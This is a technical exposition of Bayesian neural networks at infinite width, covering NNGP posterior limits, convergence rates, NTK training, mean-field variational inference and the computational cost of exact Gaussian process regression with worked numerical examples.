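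For the predictive mean and variance, this requires the prior averages of |f(x∗)| and f(x∗)² to converge. With one hidden layer and normal weights, the prior variance equals its limit at every width, so the average of f(x∗)² never changes and the average of |f(x∗)| converges. For deeper fully connected networks, Matthews and colleagues showed that the eighth moment of every output stays below a bound that does not depend on the width. Rare, very large values therefore cannot keep a fixed share of the first or second moment as N grows, and both averages converge. With infinite-variance weights, the condition fails for f(x∗)², so the theorem shows that the posterior converges but not that its variance does.

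### The Gaussian case

When the limiting prior is a Gaussian process and the noise is Gaussian with fixed variance, the limiting posterior is also a Gaussian process. The Gaussian process regression formulas with the NNGP kernel give its mean and variance.

The two ReLU inputs from the earlier example, 60 degrees apart, show what this means in numbers. After one hidden layer, both outputs have prior variance 2, and their covariance is 1.218. Suppose that a measurement at x with noise variance 0.1 gives y = 1. The matrix K + s²I is then the single number 2.1, and at the other input x′

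mean of f(x′) = 1.218 × 1 / 2.1 = 0.58

variance of f(x′) = 2 − 1.218² / 2.1 = 1.29

After the measurement, the mean at x is 0.95 and the variance is 0.095, a standard deviation of about 0.3. The 95% interval at x′ is much wider, from −1.65 to 2.81. With ten hidden layers, the covariance is 1.795, and the same measurement gives a mean of 0.85 and a variance of 0.47 at x′. A deeper ReLU prior therefore generalises more strongly from one input to the other, whether or not the real function's values at the two inputs are that closely related.

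### Error bars that ignore the targets

The posterior variance does not depend on the targets. If the measurement at x had been 10 instead of 1, the mean at x′ would be 5.80, but the variance would still be 1.29. A target of 10 is almost seven standard deviations from zero under this prior, which most people would take as a sign that the prior's scale is wrong. The independence from the targets is useful because a user can calculate the error bars for a planned set of measurements before making any of them.

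In a finite network, the covariance of the outputs is still random. The targets affect the error bars because they provide evidence about which covariance is more plausible. This effect disappears as the width grows.

The targets can affect the error bars even at infinite width if the prior leaves its own scale uncertain. Caporali, Favaro and Trevisan (2025), in *Student-t Processes as Infinite-Width Limits of Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks*, use a single unknown variance for the last layer's weights and bias and for the noise. They give it an inverse-gamma prior, a distribution over positive numbers with two parameters, a and b, for which the update has a closed form. The limiting posterior is then a Student-t process, whose values have heavier tails than normal ones. Its mean is the usual one, but its scale matrix is the usual posterior covariance multiplied by

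(2b + yᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y) / (2a + n)

where K and s² are the kernel matrix and noise variance when the unknown variance is 1. The quadratic term is the one that measures fit in the marginal likelihood, so surprising targets widen the error bars. In the two-input example, let an unknown factor with a = 2 and b = 1 multiply both the kernel and the noise variance. The variance at x′ is then 1.07 after a target of 1, and 21.4 after a target of 10.

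Those numbers describe the limiting process. Caporali and colleagues prove that the network's posterior approaches it at a rate of 1/√N, but their proof requires b to be more than 1.5 times the sum of the squared targets. The example does not meet that condition, and meeting it would require looking at the targets before choosing the prior.

### Outputs that do not learn from each other

In the Gaussian limit, a network's different outputs are independent under the prior. If the noise is also independent across outputs, the likelihood is a product with one factor per output, so the outputs stay independent in the posterior and each can be regressed separately on its own targets. If the measurement of 1 at x is of the first output only, the second output at x still has mean 0 and variance 2, and further measurements of the first output would not change this.

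People often train one network on several related tasks, hoping that features useful for one task will help with another. The limit rules this out because it makes the outputs independent. In a finite network, outputs that share hidden units are dependent, so tasks can help each other, but only a little when the network is wide. Trevisan (2023), in *Wide Deep Neural Networks with Gaussian Weights*, remarks that researchers disagree about whether independent outputs are desirable. Apollonio, Franzina and Torrisi (2025), in *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights*, call independence "usually undesirable". Independence does save computation, because all outputs measured at the same inputs with the same noise share one kernel matrix and one set of error bars.

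Apollonio and colleagues study a prior in which each hidden unit has its own random variance, shared by all the weights leaving that unit. If the variances all equal 1/N, this is the usual prior. Otherwise, the limit can be a mixture of Gaussian processes, whose outputs are dependent because they share a random covariance matrix. With Gaussian noise, the posterior is also a mixture, and conditioning on the data reweights each possible covariance matrix by the marginal likelihood it gives to the targets. Large targets for the first output put more weight on large covariances, which widens the predictions for the second output too. The theorem requires the random covariance matrix to be invertible with probability one, and the paper gives conditions on φ and the distribution of the variances that ensure it is.

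### Classification with a softmax

With a softmax likelihood, the posterior still converges, but the limit is not Gaussian. The prior over the outputs at the training inputs is Gaussian, and multiplying its density by the softmax probabilities gives a density that generally has no closed-form integral. Users need an approximation or Markov chain Monte Carlo, or they can treat the class labels as numerical targets with Gaussian noise and use the regression formulas.

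Classification with two classes needs only one output f, and the probability of the first class is the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−f)). Suppose that f(x) has prior variance 2 and that one training example at x belongs to the first class. Numerical integration gives a posterior mean of 0.73 and a variance of 1.47. Unlike a Gaussian, this posterior is skewed, because the likelihood is close to zero for large negative values of f(x) and nearly constant for large positive ones.

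Here the labels affect the variance. Two examples at x from the same class give a posterior variance of 1.21, while two examples from different classes give 1.11. With Gaussian noise the two variances would be equal. A softmax over several outputs also makes them dependent in the posterior, since the probability of each class depends on all of them.

### Testing the theorem by rejection sampling

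In *Regression*, Rasmussen and Williams suggest picturing the posterior by drawing functions from the prior and rejecting those that disagree with the observations, though they note that computing it this way would be very inefficient. Hron and colleagues used this method to test their theorem because it produces exact samples from the posterior of a finite network. Markov chain Monte Carlo does so only after a long enough run, and it is hard to verify when a run is long enough.

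The networks had three hidden layers with the error function as φ, and the noise variance was 0.01. At each of four widths, the experiment drew 2 million sets of weights from the prior. It computed each network's outputs at the training inputs and kept the weights with probability

exp(−Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² / 2s²)

With this noise level, missing a single target by 0.1 reduces the probability to 0.61, and missing it by 0.5 reduces it to about four in a million. The following numbers of networks survived:

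| Width | Accepted networks | Share of 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,187 | 0.16% |
| 10 | 6,796 | 0.34% |
| 100 | 8,348 | 0.42% |
| 1,000 | 8,596 | 0.43% |

Hron and colleagues then compared the mean and covariance of the accepted networks with those of the NNGP posterior at 100 evenly spaced inputs between −π and π. They used the relative Frobenius distance, which is based on the sum of squared differences between matrix entries. Both distances shrank as the width grew. In plots, the predictions of the widest networks were indistinguishable from those of the NNGP but clearly different from those of the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which describes infinitely wide networks trained by gradient descent.

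The accept counts also provide a test of the theorem. The probability of accepting a draw is proportional to the average of the likelihood over the prior, with the same constant at every width, so the share of accepted networks estimates the marginal likelihood up to that constant. The theorem predicts that the marginal likelihood, which is the denominator in the proof, converges. The estimate rose by a factor of 2.7 between widths 1 and 1,000, but by only 3% between 100 and 1,000, which is within two standard errors of no change.

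The experiment used one small dataset with one-dimensional inputs, and the method could not have handled a much larger one because each additional target usually reduces the share of accepted networks by some factor. The number of proposals needed therefore grows roughly exponentially with n.

### How fast the posterior converges

The theorem does not give a convergence rate. Trevisan proved the first one, assuming that φ and the likelihood have bounded slope, as a Gaussian likelihood does. If the kernel matrix of every layer is invertible on the training and test inputs together, the 1-Wasserstein distance between the network's posterior and the Gaussian process posterior is at most a constant times 1/N. Otherwise the bound is of order 1/√N. The 1-Wasserstein distance between two distributions is at least the distance between their means, so the network's predictive mean approaches the Gaussian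 process mean at least this fast.

Celli and Peccati (2025), in *Entropic bounds for conditionally Gaussian vectors and applications to neural networks*, proved that the posterior converges at a 1/N rate in total variation distance for any continuous, bounded likelihood. This bounds the error in the posterior probability of any event, for example that f(x∗) exceeds a safety threshold. Their result also covers data about the slope of the function. They note that for continuous, non-polynomial φ, the kernel matrices are invertible if the network has biases and all the inputs are different, or if it has no biases and no input is a multiple of another.

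Their bound is

D R (1 + R_N) / N

where R is the largest value of the likelihood divided by its average under the Gaussian process prior, and R_N is the same ratio for the network. The constant D does not depend on the width. In the rejection-sampling test the largest value is 1, so R is one divided by the share of accepted networks, or about 233 at width 1,000. Using this number for both ratios gives a bound of about 54,000 D/N. Total variation distance can never exceed 1, so at width 1,000 the bound is informative only if D is below about 1/54. At this width the mean and covariance already matched closely, which suggests that the bound is pessimistic, although it covers all events and not only these two summaries.

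For Gaussian noise, R has a formula:

R = √det(I + K/s²) × exp(½ yᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y)

For the single measurement of 1 in the two-input example, this is 5.8. For ten such measurements at inputs with uncorrelated function values, it would be 5.8 to the tenth power, or about 44 million. At a given width, the guarantee therefore weakens very quickly as data are added. The √(n/N) bound that Wiederhold and colleagues derived for the prior also weakens with n, but far more slowly.

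### A different route to a Gaussian posterior

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem, an older result in statistics, also gives a normal posterior in the limit, but for a model with a fixed number of parameters and a growing dataset. If the data come from the model, different parameters give distinguishable data, and the prior density is continuous and positive at the true parameters, the posterior over the parameters approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate. Its covariance shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of data points. Practitioners often cite this result to justify the Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around a network's most probable weights.

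| | Bernstein–von Mises | NNGP posterior |
|---|---|---|
| What grows | Number of data points n | Width N |
| What stays fixed | Number of parameters | Dataset |
| What becomes normal | Parameters | Function values |
| Source of normality | Accumulating data | Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise |
| Influence of the prior | Vanishes | Remains |
| Softmax likelihood | Normal limit | No normal limit |

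In the two-input example, the prior continues to matter at x′ however many times we measure at x. After 100 measurements at x with noise variance 0.1 each, the variance of f(x) is about 0.001. This is almost exactly the noise variance divided by 100, so the prior hardly matters at x. At x′ the variance has fallen only from 1.29 to 1.26, and no number of further measurements at x could bring it below 1.258. The kernel alone determines this minimum. A straight line has only two parameters, so many measurements at two different inputs would determine its value everywhere.

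The Bernstein–von Mises theorem does not carry over directly to neural networks of fixed width, because swapping hidden units changes the weights but not the distribution of the data. The NNGP result does not require identifiable weights, because it concerns only the function.

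## Weights, hidden layers and training methods in the limit

In a wide network, data can change the function a great deal while hardly moving any single weight. To see how, take one hidden layer without biases and write the output as

f(x) = Σⱼ εⱼ gⱼ(x), where gⱼ(x) = σ_w φ(zⱼ(x)) / √N

As in the derivation of the limit, each εⱼ is standard normal under the prior, and the factor σ_w/√N is part of the network. Theorists call this convention the NTK parametrisation.

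If the hidden weights are held fixed, the output is linear in the εⱼ, and a measurement y at x moves the mean of εⱼ from 0 to gⱼ(x) y / (K̂ + s²), where K̂ is the sum of the squared gⱼ(x). In the two-input ReLU example, K̂ is close to 2, y is 1 and s² is 0.1. With 10,000 hidden units, the root-mean-square value of gⱼ(x) is 0.014, so the mean of a typical εⱼ moves by 0.007 prior standard deviations and its variance falls by about 0.01%. The posterior mean of f(x) still reaches 0.95, because every shift raises f(x) and the 10,000 small contributions add up. The variance of f(x) falls from 2 to 0.095, almost entirely because of slight correlations between the εⱼ, since their individual variances barely change.

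Whether the weight posterior approaches the prior therefore depends on how we measure distance. Hron and colleagues worked this out for Bayesian linear regression as the number of weights N grows. If each weight has prior variance 1/N, the 2-Wasserstein distance between prior and posterior shrinks as 1/√N for a fixed dataset. In units of the prior standard deviation, the same distance does not shrink. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of two densities under one of them, does not depend on units and also stays above zero. In the ReLU example with K̂ = 2, the KL divergence from posterior to prior is 1.27 at any width.

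### Single weights keep their prior

Networks of different widths have different numbers of weights, so the limit of their weight posteriors has to be defined. Hron and colleagues give every network an infinite list of hidden units, of which only the first N affect the output. Any finite set of weights then has a posterior at every width, and they prove that it converges to the prior. In the NTK parametrisation, the weights in the limit are independent standard normals. With the usual scaling, where the prior variance is σ_w²/N, prior and posterior both concentrate at zero. The result covers fully connected, convolutional and attention layers with independent normal priors, under the same conditions on the likelihood as the function-space theorem.

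The proof fixes the chosen weights at arbitrary values and lets the width N grow. Each weight affects the output by an amount of order 1/√N, so the random function has the same limit whatever the values are. The marginal likelihood given those values therefore also has the same limit, and by Bayes' rule the posterior over these weights converges to their prior.

The output bias is an exception because its prior variance does not shrink with width and it shifts every prediction. If we add an output bias with prior variance 1 to the example, the target has variance 3.1. The bias then has posterior mean 0.32 and variance 0.68, even at infinite width.

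Hron and colleagues warn that this result "tells us little about behaviour of *finite* BNNs". It concerns a fixed set of weights as the network widens, whereas the function computed by a network of width 1,000 depends jointly on all its weights. If we drew every weight independently from its limiting distribution, we would get functions from the prior rather than the posterior.

We cannot treat the limit as a distribution over the weights of an infinitely wide network, because no natural map turns infinitely many weights into a function. With the usual scaling, every limiting weight is zero, so the function is just the output bias. In the NTK parametrisation, the output does not converge if we fix an infinite list of weights and let the network use more and more of them, because each doubling of the width adds terms that matter as much as all the earlier ones together. A more abstract map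 does not help either. Without an output bias, the limiting weight distribution is the same for every dataset, so a single map could not give each dataset its own posterior over functions.

### Transforming the weights

A change of variables gives a more useful description. Hron, Novak and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Bayesian neural networks have a simple weight posterior*, start from the fact that the output layer is a Bayesian linear regression once the hidden weights are fixed. Let G be the n-by-N matrix with entries gⱼ(xᵢ). Given the hidden weights, the output weights have a normal posterior with

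covariance Σ = (I + GᵀG/s²)⁻¹ and mean μ = ΣGᵀy/s²

Subtracting μ and multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) turns the output weights into independent standard normal variables at any width. The transformation does not change the hidden weights, whose posterior density is their prior density times the marginal likelihood of a Gaussian process with kernel matrix K̂ = GGᵀ. This likelihood depends on the hidden weights only through K̂.

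As every hidden layer widens, K̂ converges to the NNGP kernel matrix K, which does not depend on the hidden weights. The factor becomes a constant, and the hidden weights keep their prior. Hron and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between the standard normal distribution and the posterior of the transformed weights goes to zero. The theorem assumes a linear output layer, normal priors and Gaussian noise with s² > 0. Without the transformation, the divergence converges instead to the KL divergence between the NNGP prior and posterior, which is 13.2 for the single measurement in the example. (This is larger than 1.27 because it averages over the prior instead of the posterior.)

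To sample from the posterior of a very wide network, one can draw the hidden weights from the prior, then draw the output weights from the regression posterior given those hidden weights. The output weights depend strongly on the hidden weights through the mean μ and covariance Σ of this regression posterior, so layers that are independent under the prior become dependent under the posterior.

At finite width, Markov chain Monte Carlo on the transformed weights can correct the remaining error. Hron and colleagues used Langevin Monte Carlo, which moves the weights along the gradient of the log posterior and adds random noise. They measured its speed by the effective sample size, the number of independent draws that would be as informative as the chain's correlated ones. For a network with three hidden layers and 256 images from CIFAR-10, the transformation raised the effective sample size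 per step by up to 50 times, with the largest gain at width 1,024, while each step took at most 1.5 times as long.

The gains persisted in some cases where the dataset was much larger than the network's width. The same kind of network at width 1,024 still mixed about ten times faster with 40,960 images. A residual convolutional network with 128 to 512 channels mixed at least ten times faster with about 1,000 images, but no faster with about 10,000. Hron and colleagues suggest that the larger dataset was too large relative to the width for the theory to apply, or that both chains were still far from equilibrium after 3 million steps.

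Pezzetti, Favaro and Peluchetti (2024), in *Function-Space MCMC for Bayesian Wide Neural Networks*, applied the preconditioned Crank–Nicolson algorithm to the transformed weights. The algorithm proposes new weights by shrinking the current ones slightly and adding normal noise, in proportions that leave a standard normal distribution unchanged. If the target distribution were exactly standard normal, the algorithm would accept every proposal. They proved that the acceptance probability approaches 1 as the width grows, without any tuning of the step size. Sampling therefore gets easier with width, although it usually gets harder as the number of dimensions rises.

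### Hidden layers do not learn

The argument about K̂ also shows why the limit has no feature learning. Data can change the hidden layers only by favouring hidden weights whose K̂ makes the data more likely. When K̂ is the same for practically all draws from the prior, the data favour none of them over the others, and conditioning leaves the hidden-layer kernel unchanged. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) derives the same result for the pre-activations of the last hidden layer, whose posterior equals their prior, and extends it to all earlier layers. The book calls this "somewhat tragic", since learning representations is the main reason for having many layers.

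In the ReLU example, the variance of K̂ at x is 20/N, so at width 10,000 K̂ has mean 2 and standard deviation about 0.045. Conditioning on a very surprising target, y = 10, makes larger values of K̂ more likely, but it raises the average only from 2 to about 2.02, because the prior contains hardly any networks with a much larger K̂. With y = 1, the average falls by about a hundredth as much. Both shifts are of order 1/N.

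The absence of feature learning depends on the scaling of the weights. Other parametrisations keep it even at infinite width.

### Gradient descent and the neural tangent kernel

Most people train networks by gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly moves them in the direction that reduces the training error. For a wide network, this also leads to a Gaussian process, but generally to a different one. The difference comes from the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018:

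Θ(x, x′) = Σ over all weights w of (∂f(x)/∂w) (∂f(x′)/∂w)

With very small steps on the squared error, the chain rule gives the change of the output at x over time:

df(x)/dt = −η Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

where η is the learning rate. In general Θ changes as the weights move. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, proved that in the NTK parametrisation, with a learning rate below a threshold, a wide network stays within order 1/√N of its linear approximation around the starting weights. This is called lazy training, and Θ stays constant in the limit. They also trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 images from MNIST. The relative change in the input and output weights shrank as 1/√N, and the change in the weights between hidden layers shrank as 1/N.

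With Θ constant, the equation has a simple solution. If f₀ is the network's function before training, training to convergence gives

f(x) = f₀(x) − Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (f₀(X) − y)

where X stands for the training inputs. The starting function f₀ is a draw from the NNGP prior, so f(x) is normally distributed over random starting weights. To draw from the NNGP posterior with noise-free targets, we can use the same formula with the NNGP kernel K in place of Θ. Gradient descent thus starts from a function with covariance K but corrects its errors with Θ. Lee and colleagues point out that the result is not the posterior of any probabilistic model, except when the two kernels are proportional, as they are when φ is the identity and there are no biases.

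In *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020) trace the mismatch to the hidden layers. The output weights contribute exactly K to the sum that defines Θ, and the earlier layers contribute the rest, Θ − K. Training only the output layer therefore removes the mismatch, and each trained network becomes a draw from the NNGP posterior with noise-free targets. To train all the layers and still get a posterior, He and colleagues add a fixed random function with covariance Θ − K to each network before training. The trained networks are then draws from the posterior of a Gaussian process with prior kernel Θ.

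For the ReLU example with one hidden layer, Θ is 4 at a single input and 1.88 between the two inputs, while K is 2 and 1.218. After a noise-free target of 1 at x, the predictions at x′ are:

| Procedure | Mean at x′ | Variance at x′ |
|---|---|---|
| NNGP posterior, or gradient descent on the output layer only | 0.61 | 1.26 |
| Gradient descent on all layers | 0.47 | 1.30 |
| Gradient descent on all layers with the added random function | 0.47 | 3.11 |

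Gradient descent on all layers cannot give a smaller variance than the NNGP posterior, because for a function with covariance K, conditioning with K is the linear correction that minimises the variance. He et al. prove that the three covariances follow the order in the table for any dataset. The last covariance is much larger here mainly because its prior variance is 4 instead of 2.

### Noisy gradients with weight decay

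Gradient descent can reach the NNGP posterior if it also has noise and weight decay, a force that pulls every weight towards zero. Naveh, Ben David and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting the Outputs of Finite Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Gradients*, compute the gradient of the total squared error E on the full dataset and change the weights at each step by

Δw = −η (γw + ∇E) + √(4ηs²) ξ

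where γ is the strength of the weight decay and ξ is fresh standard normal noise. When the learning rate is small and training runs long enough, the distribution of the weights settles at a density proportional to

exp(−γ|w|²/(4s²) − E/(2s²))

This is the posterior of a Bayesian network with noise variance s² and prior weight variance 2s²/γ. To match the prior variance σ_w²/N, the weight decay must grow with the width N as γ = 2s²N/σ_w². With s² = 0.1 and σ_w² = 2, γ is 100 at width 1,000. The function-space theorem then implies that the trained network's outputs follow the NNGP posterior as N grows.

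The solution of plain gradient descent depends on the starting function f₀. With noise and weight decay, this dependence disappears and the weights move far from their initial values, but the hidden-layer kernel still does not change in the infinite-width limit.

The derivation assumes ergodicity, meaning that averages over a long training run equal averages over the posterior. Naveh and colleagues could not prove this, but they need it only for the mean output, and in their experiments the theory accurately predicted the outputs of trained networks. The outputs also became uncorrelated with their past values much faster than the weights did. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent departs further from the derivation's assumptions, because its noise comes from the random choice of training examples, depends on the current weights and is stronger in some directions than in others. Naveh and colleagues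 argue that the difference is small at low learning rates but do not prove it.

### Why mean-field approximations ignore the data

Variational inference approximates the posterior with the best member of a simpler family of distributions. It maximises the evidence lower bound, which is the average log-likelihood under the approximation minus the KL divergence from the approximation to the prior. In the mean-field version, the approximation is a normal distribution in which all weights are independent. It needs only a mean and a variance for each weight, so it takes little computation even for large networks.

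Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, proved that the best mean-field approximation converges to the NNGP prior over functions as the width grows. The theorem holds at any fixed depth and for any fixed dataset, under two conditions:

- φ is odd, meaning that φ(−z) = −φ(z), and has bounded slope, as tanh and the error function do.
- The likelihood is Gaussian with the same noise variance for every example.

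An output bias can still fit a constant, such as the average target. The result also covers the sigmoid, because it is an odd function plus a constant. For logistic and Student-t likelihoods, Coker and colleagues proved that the mean and variance of the outputs revert to their prior values, but did not prove this for the whole distribution.

By the earlier formulas, the exact posterior mean of εⱼ given the hidden weights is proportional to gⱼ(x), which is as likely to be negative as positive when φ is odd. The direction in which an output weight should move therefore depends on its hidden unit's weights. An approximation with independent weights cannot represent this dependence, so it can use only the average shift, which is zero.

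The approximation could instead move the means of the hidden weights, so that gⱼ(x) has a predictable sign, but this is expensive. With one hidden layer, unit weight and bias variances, and a φ whose slope is at most 1, Coker and colleagues show that the predicted mean satisfies

|E[f(x)]| ≤ (2/√N) (1 + |x|/√d) × KL

where KL is the divergence from the approximation to the prior. For an input with |x| = √d, a mean of 1 requires a divergence of at least 25 at width 10,000 and 250 at width one million. The optimum cannot afford this. The prior itself belongs to the mean-field family and has zero divergence, so the divergence of the best approximation is at most the improvement in average log-likelihood over the prior. That improvement has an upper limit that does not depend on N, so the mean goes to zero. A similar bound shows that the variance returns to its prior value. With Gaussian noise,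 the average log-likelihood depends only on these two quantities, so the improvement vanishes and the divergence goes to zero with it.

The divergence can grow in proportion to the number of training examples n, so the proof requires n^(L+1)/N to be small, where L is the number of hidden layers and N is the width. With one hidden layer and 1,000 examples, the width must be well above one million. In experiments the problem appeared at much smaller widths. With one hidden layer and two training targets, −1 and +1, the predicted mean was within about 0.01 of zero at widths above 1,000. On two real datasets and several synthetic ones, tanh networks fitted the data worse as they grew wider.

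The theorem does not cover ReLU, which is not an odd function. ReLU's average output is positive, so an independent shift of the output weights can have some effect. Coker and colleagues constructed a dataset that a very wide ReLU network with a mean-field approximation fits. On other datasets, the approximation sometimes underfit, staying close to the prior, and the fit generally worsened with width.

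### Tempering the likelihood

A common remedy is to give the KL term less weight by multiplying it by a temperature T below 1. This is the same as raising the likelihood to the power 1/T, or as dividing the noise variance by 1/T. Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, asked in October 2026 how fast T must fall as the network widens. They studied networks with one hidden layer and φ equal to the identity, with inputs rescaled so that their average outer product is the identity matrix. For temperatures T = τ/N^c, with positive constants τ and c, the best mean-field approximation has these limits:

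| c | Predicted mean | Predicted variance |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Prior (zero) | Prior |
| 1/2 | Between zero and least squares, depending on τ | Prior |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | Least squares | Prior |
| 1 | Least squares | Between zero and the prior, depending on τ |
| Above 1 | Least squares | Zero |

The predicted mean and variance respond to T at different rates because they come from different units. In the best approximation, at most one hidden unit has non-zero weight means, and it produces the whole predicted mean. The penalty for a given mean is proportional to T√N, while the gain in fit does not depend on the width N, so the mean can differ from zero only if T falls at least as fast as 1/√N. All N units contribute to the variance, and each unit's variance stays at its prior value unless T falls at least as fast as 1/N.

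At c = 1/2, one value of τ gives the NNGP posterior mean, and at c = 1 another value gives the posterior variance, but no schedule of this form gives both. Zhang and Randrianarisoa confirmed this in a simulation with 40 examples and two input dimensions, where the NNGP posterior at a test input had mean 1.03 and variance 0.25. At a width of about 268 million, the schedule with c = 1/2 gave the right mean but left the variance at its prior value of 0.5. The schedule with c = 1 gave the right variance, but its mean was 2.05, the least-squares prediction, which ignores the prior. Several earlier papers recommend temperatures of order 1/N, which would produce this unregularised mean in this setting. It is not yet known whether nonlinear or deeper networks behave the same way.

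## Why exact inference takes cubic time and quadratic memory

Exact regression with the NNGP kernel avoids the problems of the mean-field approximation because it needs no approximation. Its computational demands come from linear algebra. The posterior mean, the posterior variance and the marginal likelihood all depend on one n-by-n matrix, A = K + s²I, through its inverse or its determinant. The standard method factorises A once, which takes cubic time, and reuses the factor to compute all three quantities without inverting A.

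### One computation from start to finish

Rasmussen and Williams give the standard method as Algorithm 2.1 of their book, and *A Practical Implementation of Gaussian Process Regression* (2019) explains it in detail. The steps are:

1. Compute the kernel value for every pair of training inputs and add s² to the diagonal. Because K is symmetric, n(n + 1)/2 values are enough.
2. Find the matrix C, with zeros everywhere above its diagonal, for which A = CCᵀ. This is the Cholesky factorisation.
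3. Solve Cu = y for u, then Cᵀα = u for α. The result is α = A⁻¹y, the n coefficients of the posterior mean.
4. Add up the logarithms of the diagonal entries of C and double the sum. This is log det A, because the determinant of a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries. Together with yᵀα, it gives the marginal likelihood.
5. For each test input x∗, compute the n kernel values in k∗. The mean is k∗ᵀα. For the variance, solve Cv = k∗ and subtract the sum of the squared entries of v from k(x∗, x∗).

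The equations in steps 3 and 5 are easy to solve because C is triangular. The first equation of Cu = y contains only one unknown, and each later equation adds one more.

For the ReLU network with one hidden layer and the two inputs 60 degrees apart, a noise variance of 0.1 gives A diagonal entries of 2.1 and off-diagonal entries of 1.218. C has 1.449 and 1.180 on its diagonal and 0.841 below it. If the targets are 1 and 2, the two solves give u = (0.690, 1.203) and α = (−0.115, 1.019). The log-determinant is 2(log 1.449 + log 1.180) = 1.07, and the log marginal likelihood is −3.34. At a test input halfway between the two, 30 degrees from each, both entries of k∗ are 1.762. The mean there is 1.762 × (−0.115 + 1.019) = 1.59, and the variance is 2 − 1.87 = 0.13.

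### Where n³/3 comes from

Matching the entries of A and CCᵀ gives a formula for each entry of C in terms of the columns to its left:

cⱼⱼ = √(aⱼⱼ − Σₘ cⱼₘ²)

cᵢⱼ = (aᵢⱼ − Σₘ cᵢₘ cⱼₘ) / cⱼⱼ,  i > j

Both sums run over m = 1, …, j − 1. A program computes them with three nested loops, over the column j, the row i and the index m, and each pass through the innermost loop does one multiplication and one subtraction. Column j has n − j + 1 entries on or below the diagonal, and each takes j − 1 passes. The total number of passes is therefore

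Σⱼ (j − 1)(n − j + 1) = (n³ − n)/6

and two operations per pass make (n³ − n)/3. The n(n − 1)/2 divisions and n square roots hardly matter when n is large. Artemev, Burt and van der Wilk (2021), in *Tighter Bounds on the Log Marginal Likelihood of Gaussian Process Regression*, give the same figure of roughly n³/3 operations, with n(n + 1)/2 distinct entries to store.

In a triangular solve, the i-th unknown takes i − 1 multiplications, i − 1 subtractions and one division, so all n unknowns take exactly n² operations. The table gives the amount of computation in each step and the time it takes for n = 50,000 on a machine that does 10¹² operations per second.

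| Step | Operations | Time at n = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fill K | n(n + 1)/2 kernel values | Depends on the kernel |
| Cholesky factorisation | n³/3 | 42 s |
| Two triangular solves for α | 2n² | 0.005 s |
| Log-determinant | n logarithms | Negligible |
| Mean at one test input | 2n, plus n kernel values | 0.0000001 s |
| Variance at one test input | n² | 0.0025 s |

Predictive variances take far longer to compute than predictive means. For 10,000 test inputs, the means take about a millisecond once the kernel values are available, while the variances take 25 seconds, more than half as long as the factorisation.

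### What a change of settings repeats

New targets at the same inputs require only two more solves. A new training point adds one row to C, which takes one solve to compute. A new noise variance changes only the diagonal of A, so K stays the same, but every entry of C changes and the factorisation must be redone. To try many noise variances, users can instead compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of K. This takes several times as many operations as a Cholesky factorisation, but each further noise variance then takes only about n operations.

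Changing the weight variance, bias variance or φ generally changes K as well. Trying different depths takes less computation, because the recursion for a network with ten hidden layers also computes the kernels of all the shallower networks. Each depth still needs its own factorisation.

Users often tune the settings by following the gradient of the marginal likelihood, and the slowest part of the gradient to compute is the derivative of the log-determinant. For a setting θ, this derivative is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of A⁻¹ ∂A/∂θ. Artemev and colleagues note that computing it directly requires solving n linear systems. Given C, the n pairs of triangular solves take 2n³ operations, six times as many as the factorisation, but software that exploits the symmetry of A⁻¹ needs only 2n³/3. With such software, one gradient step takes about n³ operations including the factorisation,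 or two minutes at n = 50,000. At that size, 100 steps take three and a half hours, not counting the time to refill K.

### From thousands of points to millions

In double precision each number occupies 8 bytes, so the full matrix needs 8n² bytes. Doubling the data multiplies the memory by four and the factorisation time by eight.

| Training points | Memory for the full matrix | Operations | Time at 10¹² per second |
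|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.8 GB | 3.3 × 10¹¹ | 0.3 seconds |
| 50,000 | 20 GB | 4.2 × 10¹³ | 42 seconds |
| 1 million | 8 TB | 3.3 × 10¹⁷ | 3.9 days |
| 5 million | 200 TB | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | 1.3 years |

On a single machine, memory usually becomes the limit before computing time does. At 200,000 points the factorisation would take 44 minutes, but the matrix would occupy 320 GB. *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (Adlam, Lee and colleagues, 2023) puts the largest linear system that a standard CPU can solve at a little above 50,000 points.

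Storing only one triangle of the symmetric kernel matrix halves the memory. Adlam and colleagues did this for five million images. They split the triangle into about 500,000 blocks of 5,000 by 5,000 entries, which still took up about 100 TB on disk.

### The price of a kernel entry

For a fully connected network, computing a kernel entry takes one inner product of two inputs and L applications of a short formula. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 colour pixels, or 3,072 numbers, so the inner products needed to fill K for 50,000 such images take about 8 × 10¹² operations, a fifth as many as the factorisation.

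Convolutional kernels take far longer to compute, because their recursion tracks covariances between positions. If the network has a separate output weight for every position, each pair of CIFAR-10 images needs 1,024 covariances per layer, one for each pixel. If the network instead averages over positions before the output (global average pooling), the recursion needs the covariance of every position in one image with every position in the other, or about a million per layer. For such a network, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, had to evaluate a matrix with 6 × 10⁷ rows and columns, one for each pixel of the dataset's 60,000 images. This typically took 1,200 GPU hours in double precision. The averaging then reduces the matrix to 60,000 by 60,000.

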